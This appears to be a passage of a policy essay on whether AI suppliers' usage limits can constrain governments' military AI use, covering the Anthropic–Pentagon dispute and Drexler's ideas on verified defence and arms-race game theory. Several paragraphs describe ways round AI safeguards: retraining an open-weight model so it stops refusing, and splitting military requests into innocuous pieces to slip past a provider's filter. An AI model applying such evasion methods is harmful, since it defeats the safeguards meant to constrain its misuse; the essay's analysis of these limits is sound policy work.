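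The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion remained in force, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

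Even if Anthropic finally won its case, its limits would not bind the Pentagon. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to reject the company's terms and choose another supplier, as it had already done. Refusal stops a government only if every capable supplier refuses. If there were four such suppliers, each with an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

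Anthropic's limits also probably would not have stopped the Pentagon from combining services. The Pentagon's Emil Michael told CNBC in November that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The petition contradicts him, since it lists only two remaining restrictions. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, but the Pentagon used Claude to support operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed, which fits the petition better. If the petition is right, the Pentagon could have connected Claude to planning, logistics and targeting services without breaking the terms, as long as people stayed in charge of the weapons.

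The refusal did lead to a slow changeover, and to court papers in which foreign governments could read what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do. A rival might not get that warning from a country where companies cannot sue the defence ministry. In *Locked Down*, a commentary on AI policy, Leicht argues that states have kept their monopoly on force by absorbing each powerful technology, from tanks to supercomputers. If they do the same with AI, a supplier's power to refuse may not last long.

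### Models that nobody can withdraw

A government that every supplier turned away could still use open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these were about four months behind the best closed models. Developers of open-weight models may attach licence terms, but they cannot switch off a copy that a government runs on its own computers. A government can also retrain its copy so that it stops refusing requests.

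For a state in this position, the four-month lag may matter less than the changeover, which took the Pentagon more than four months even with leading models to choose from. The four-month figure is also an average across tasks, and open-weight models lagged further on AISI's long simulated attack, which is closer to what an armed force would want than its short tests are.

The four-month lag also depends on companies continuing to release strong models. If they all stopped, a state relying on its last download would be 16 months behind after a year. An agreement to stop releases could therefore restrict a state with no leading AI company more than any terms of service could. It would not restrict the United States or China, which can train their own models.

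### Narrow inputs and divided capabilities

Developers can also limit what a service can do by restricting the information and resources it receives. Drexler argues in the 2019 report that this works even if nobody understands the system's inner workings. For example, a freight service might accept only street addresses and parcel weights, so that no one could ask it to supply an army in the field.

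This works best against an outside customer. A government that owns the service, or can order its owner to cooperate, can simply change what it accepts. Even an outside customer can split a military job into pieces that look civilian, since an orchestrator divides tasks anyway. Suppose the provider's filter would catch a complete military request 90% of the time, but catches each of 20 harmless-looking pieces only 2% of the time. The chance that it catches at least one piece is

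1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

A provider could do better by examining all of a customer's requests together, but it would then have to watch honest customers just as closely.

Narrow inputs also give less protection when the service runs on a general model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later essay, says that Drexler's report neglected this case. A freight service built on such a model may have narrow inputs only because a thin layer of software restricts them. Whoever controls the model can remove that layer without training anything.

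Drexler suggests a different kind of limit when discussing how centralised AI development might become. Policymakers might want strong capabilities in one place, where they are easier to control, or they might divide complementary capabilities among organisations, which would then depend on one another and could see some of one another's work. He does not state a preference.

Dividing AI services among companies in one country is a weak barrier to a determined government. At least 21 companies supplied parts of Maven, and a contractor working for the Pentagon combined these parts. A government can also buy the companies' products separately, pass a law or take the companies over. Dividing the services among countries should be a stronger barrier, because no single government can give orders to all the owners.

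How long a break with foreign partners would delay a state depends on which services it gets from them. Suppose it relies on them for a language model, a supply-planning service and a database of materials built from years of laboratory tests, which it could replace in 6, 12 and 36 months respectively. If it worked on all three at once, the break would delay it by 36 months. If it had secretly copied the database beforehand, the delay would fall to 12. Partners who want to keep the services divided between countries would therefore have to run the ones that take longest to replace on their own computers and supply only answers. Even then, a customer who collected enough answers could train an imitation.

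| Limit | How a determined government gets round it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Changes supplier | Months of changeover |
| Trained refusals and filters | Uses its own or an open-weight model | A lag of about four months, if it has no leading company of its own |
| Narrow inputs | Takes over the service, or splits its requests | Little, if it controls the underlying model |
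| Division among domestic companies | Hires an integrator or passes a law | Months to years of systems integration |
| Division among countries | Copies or rebuilds the missing parts | As long as the slowest part takes |

The more a division of services constrains a government, the less willing that government will be to accept it. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a supplier might block functions the Pentagon considered necessary. A government that will not accept such a veto from a domestic company is unlikely to accept one from a foreign state. The 1932 French plan to place airliners under international ownership met similar resistance.

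### Using services for defence

Drexler's larger proposal does not try to stop states from joining services. In the 2019 report he describes a world that could stay secure even if some very capable AI systems, or the people using them, were hostile. It involves four steps:

1. AI services compete in simulations, some designing attacks and others designing defences.
2. States deploy the successful defences before anyone needs them, with more resources than the simulations called for.
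3. Continuing surveillance of physical activity sets an upper limit on what any untrusted party could do.
4. Security services use that information to prevent threats, and better designs allow them to intervene more mildly.

He would tilt the simulations towards the attackers by letting them use better technology than they are likely to have, and give the proposed defences a very large advantage in numbers. The aim is to find defences that win by such a wide margin that an error in the simulation would not matter much. As evidence that some defences can be complete, he cites an operating system with mathematically proven security. But such a proof covers only the software and the assumptions behind it, and not, for example, a bribed employee.

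Simulations of war would face the same shortage of data as the Air Force's planning experiments, and an attacker might use something the designers had left out. The contests would also leave their owner with a library of tested attacks, which could serve as part of the virtual arsenal Gubrud feared. The preparation for defence might frighten rivals unless they could check what happened to the attack designs. Drexler sets aside how people would perceive such a programme and says his sketch raises more questions than it can explore.

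Drexler's later essays apply the idea to rival states and add a method of verification, structured transparency, which reveals an agreed fact to an inspector and hides the rest. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) describes tools for controlling who receives which information. If two states agreed to limit their stocks of a certain missile, and software read the factories' records, one tool could remove names and locations and another could reject questions outside the agreement. Others could limit how often the inspectors ask, restrict access to certain times, or require both governments to approve a request.

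The limit on frequency matters because small disclosures add up. One yes-or-no answer can distinguish between only two possibilities, but twelve can distinguish among 4,096 (2¹²). An inspector free to choose the questions could work out a factory's location from a dozen answers, so the agreement must fix the questions as well as their number.

Both the inspected state and the inspector also have to trust the software. Drexler thinks confidence could grow from an imperfect start, with diverse AI systems checking one another's work. Hardware that provides evidence of what a computer has run could help too. He acknowledges difficulties with computing demands, reliability and trust.

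In his May 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation*, published in AI Prospects, Drexler claims that these technologies could move states from the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds towards the safest. Verification would let outsiders tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and defences built in huge numbers would give defence the advantage.

Defences are not always harmless. A state that could stop every retaliatory missile could attack its neighbours without fearing their response. If one state completed its defences a year before its rival, the rival would be exposed for that year. Drexler's plan therefore calls for coordinated deployment, in which neither side gets far ahead. This is much harder than either side building good defences alone.

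### What the payoff table requires

*Coercive Cooperation* includes a table with illustrative numbers for what two great powers would gain or lose from cooperation (building defences) or domination (seeking offensive superiority). Each cell gives the state's result first and its rival's second.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
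| **State seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Drexler's question marks stand for deep uncertainty about who would win. He says that states would choose mutual cooperation if they had mutual confidence and chose rationally, but that they do not consider it because they think defence on this scale is impossible.

Feasibility alone would not be enough, because the payoffs in the table form a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival cooperates, seeking domination yields 100 and cooperating yields 95. If the rival seeks domination, cooperating yields −100, while seeking it too leads to an open race that yields 0 on average if each side is equally likely to win. The two sides need enough confidence in each other to change that calculation, and Drexler says that any path to his goal must include confidence-building measures.

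Suppose a cheating state has a chance d of being caught early enough for its rival to respond, which would leave both in the open race, worth 0. Cheating is then worth 100 × (1 − d), and cooperating is worth more when d is above 5%. On these figures, even poor inspections would deter a state that weighs its expected payoffs.

The low threshold depends on the small gap between 95 and 100. In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler explains this gap by assuming logarithmic value, under which each doubling of resources is worth the same. If AI multiplied the combined economy of two equal states a thousandfold, sharing it equally would give each state 1,000 times its present resources, while taking 90% would give the winner 1,800 times its present resources. On the logarithmic scale, sharing is worth 92% as much as winning. If the economy grew only tenfold, sharing would be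 worth 80% as much, and a state would gain by cheating unless d were above 20%.

Drexler also concedes that his figures reflect material welfare and may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred territory. If a government valued victory at 200 instead of 100, an open race would be worth 50 to it on average. Cooperation would then be better only if d were above 70%.

A state must also worry about a rival that cheats regardless. Return to the original figures and let the state put the chance of an honest rival at 20%, the starting point of the suspicious government in the earlier example. Cooperation is worth

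0.2 × 95 − 0.8 × 100 × (1 − d)

which is better than the open race only if d is above 76%. Inspections that are good enough to deter a cheat may therefore be far from good enough to persuade a suspicious government to join.

### Today's forces and next year's

Drexler expects AI to expand what he calls general implementation capacity. In AI Prospects' *The Platform*, he divides it into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and argues that AI can speed up every stage. A state with enough of this capacity could take a new system from design to use, and correct its faults, far faster than states can now.

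This capacity is the basis for the strongest form of the recomposition objection. If a state can make almost anything quickly, an inspector who counts its missiles today learns little about how many it will have next year. The state could comply with every limit in good faith and still be able to exceed them all within a few months.

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (AI Prospects, December 2024), Drexler replies that verified defences on a massive scale could neutralise existing offensive weapons and prevent the deployment of new ones. He considers the usual question of whether a technology favours attack or defence misleading, because it assumes that each side spends about the same on both. If states could prove that they were building defences, they could build enough to vastly outnumber anyone's offensive weapons. A comment on the forum post *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*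 likewise concludes from his work that better verification would let states separate the resources they commit to defence from those available for offence.

Large enough verified defences can give a state time to respond to a secret build-up, even when attack is much cheaper than defence. If each unit spent on offence cancels five spent on defence, a state with 1,000 units of verified defences can withstand up to 200 units of offensive forces. A rival that secretly converts factories to make 20 offensive units a month would need 10 months to build that many. If the state needs 9 months to notice and respond, it has a margin of one month.

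Now suppose the rival's factories double their output every month after the first. They make 20 units, then 40, 80 and 160, and their total passes 200 during the fourth month, so the response comes at least five months late. To last 10 months against this growth, the state would need about 102,000 units of defences, roughly 100 times as many as before.

Drexler's point is that a state with the same productive capacity might be able to build that many. But those factories could also make offensive weapons. He notes that some very fast production machines can make only one product, so inspectors might check which machines a state has. A state with general implementation capacity could build new machines, however. In *Coercive Cooperation* he counts the continuity between offensive and defensive technology as an advantage, because investments from the arms race would become foundations for defence,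 but the same continuity would let a state return to building offensive weapons.

Any workable version of the reply must therefore control what the factories make after the defences are in place. Drexler includes this condition when he says, in summary, that advanced AI resources "can thwart anything" if they are "properly positioned". His example is a system that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and intervenes before anyone can make a pandemic organism. He admits that this immediately suggests dystopian prospects. An equivalent for weapons would need monitors, and some means of intervening, inside the laboratories and factories of every major power, where Daley's conflict between detection and disclosure would be most severe.

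### Getting from an arms race to stable defence

AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the order in which Drexler expects the necessary capabilities to arrive. Provably secure software comes first, because AI is already good at writing code and proving theorems. Structured transparency comes second, because it relies on such software. Large productive capacity comes third, followed by the ability to deploy and adapt new systems on a large scale. Overwhelming numbers of verifiably defensive systems come last, because they depend on everything else.

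If Drexler is right, states will have verification tools before they have very fast factories, and could install monitors while conversion is still slow. But they will also be able to mass-produce offensive weapons before the defences are ready. He adds that rapid progress could compress the sequence without changing its order, which would leave less time to install the monitors.

He does not expect governments to change course soon, so he proposes that they prepare contingency plans now, continue to compete, and make a "late pivot" to cooperation when the risks become too obvious to ignore. Analysts would first study defensive systems and hold unofficial talks with their counterparts abroad. Growing uncertainty would then push governments into negotiations. After that, they would deploy verified defences and adjust their forces together. He thinks the change in forces might take years, or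 only months in faster scenarios.

A late pivot depends on both sides remaining unsure who is winning. Drexler believes this uncertainty will last, because no government can know how fast AI will advance, what its rivals have developed in secret or how AI-directed forces would fare against each other. He also warns that a nuclear state that thought it was losing might take extreme measures. The pivot must therefore happen after the states have built the productive capacity needed for defence, but before either becomes confident of victory. If capacity doubles every month, that period could be very short, and a government would find it hard to know when it had begun.

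Drexler expects three obstacles: governments that do not realise defence is feasible, military institutions organised around winning, and fear that the other side will exploit any concession. One side could press the other to overcome them, which he calls coercive cooperation. He prefers warnings to threats of punishment. A warning, in the strategist Thomas Schelling's sense, tells an opponent what will follow naturally from its choices. Drexler writes that if a rival understands the offer and still refuses, it may have hostile intent. But the rival may equally doubt the inspections, as both superpowers did during the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons, so a refusal is weak evidence of hostility unless the verification is plainly good.

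Another approach is to inspect what states are learning to build before they build it. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, part of a proposal from the AI Futures Project, recommends "Total Research Transparency" and would let the American and Chinese governments see how each other's computing power is used. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the wider proposal as an arms control deal under which the two countries would regulate advanced AI together. Open research would give earlier warning than a count of weapons, but it would disclose far more than Drexler's yes-or-no answers. It could also miss the joining of existing services, which needs little research or computing.

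*Defense-favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches for near-term AI, suggests that secure AI systems could reduce the disclosure by acting as intermediaries that examine sensitive information without passing it on. An intermediary that read both sides' factory plans and reported only whether either was preparing to break the agreement would come closest to answering the question about next year's forces. It would also hold both countries' most valuable secrets, so each government would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with it.
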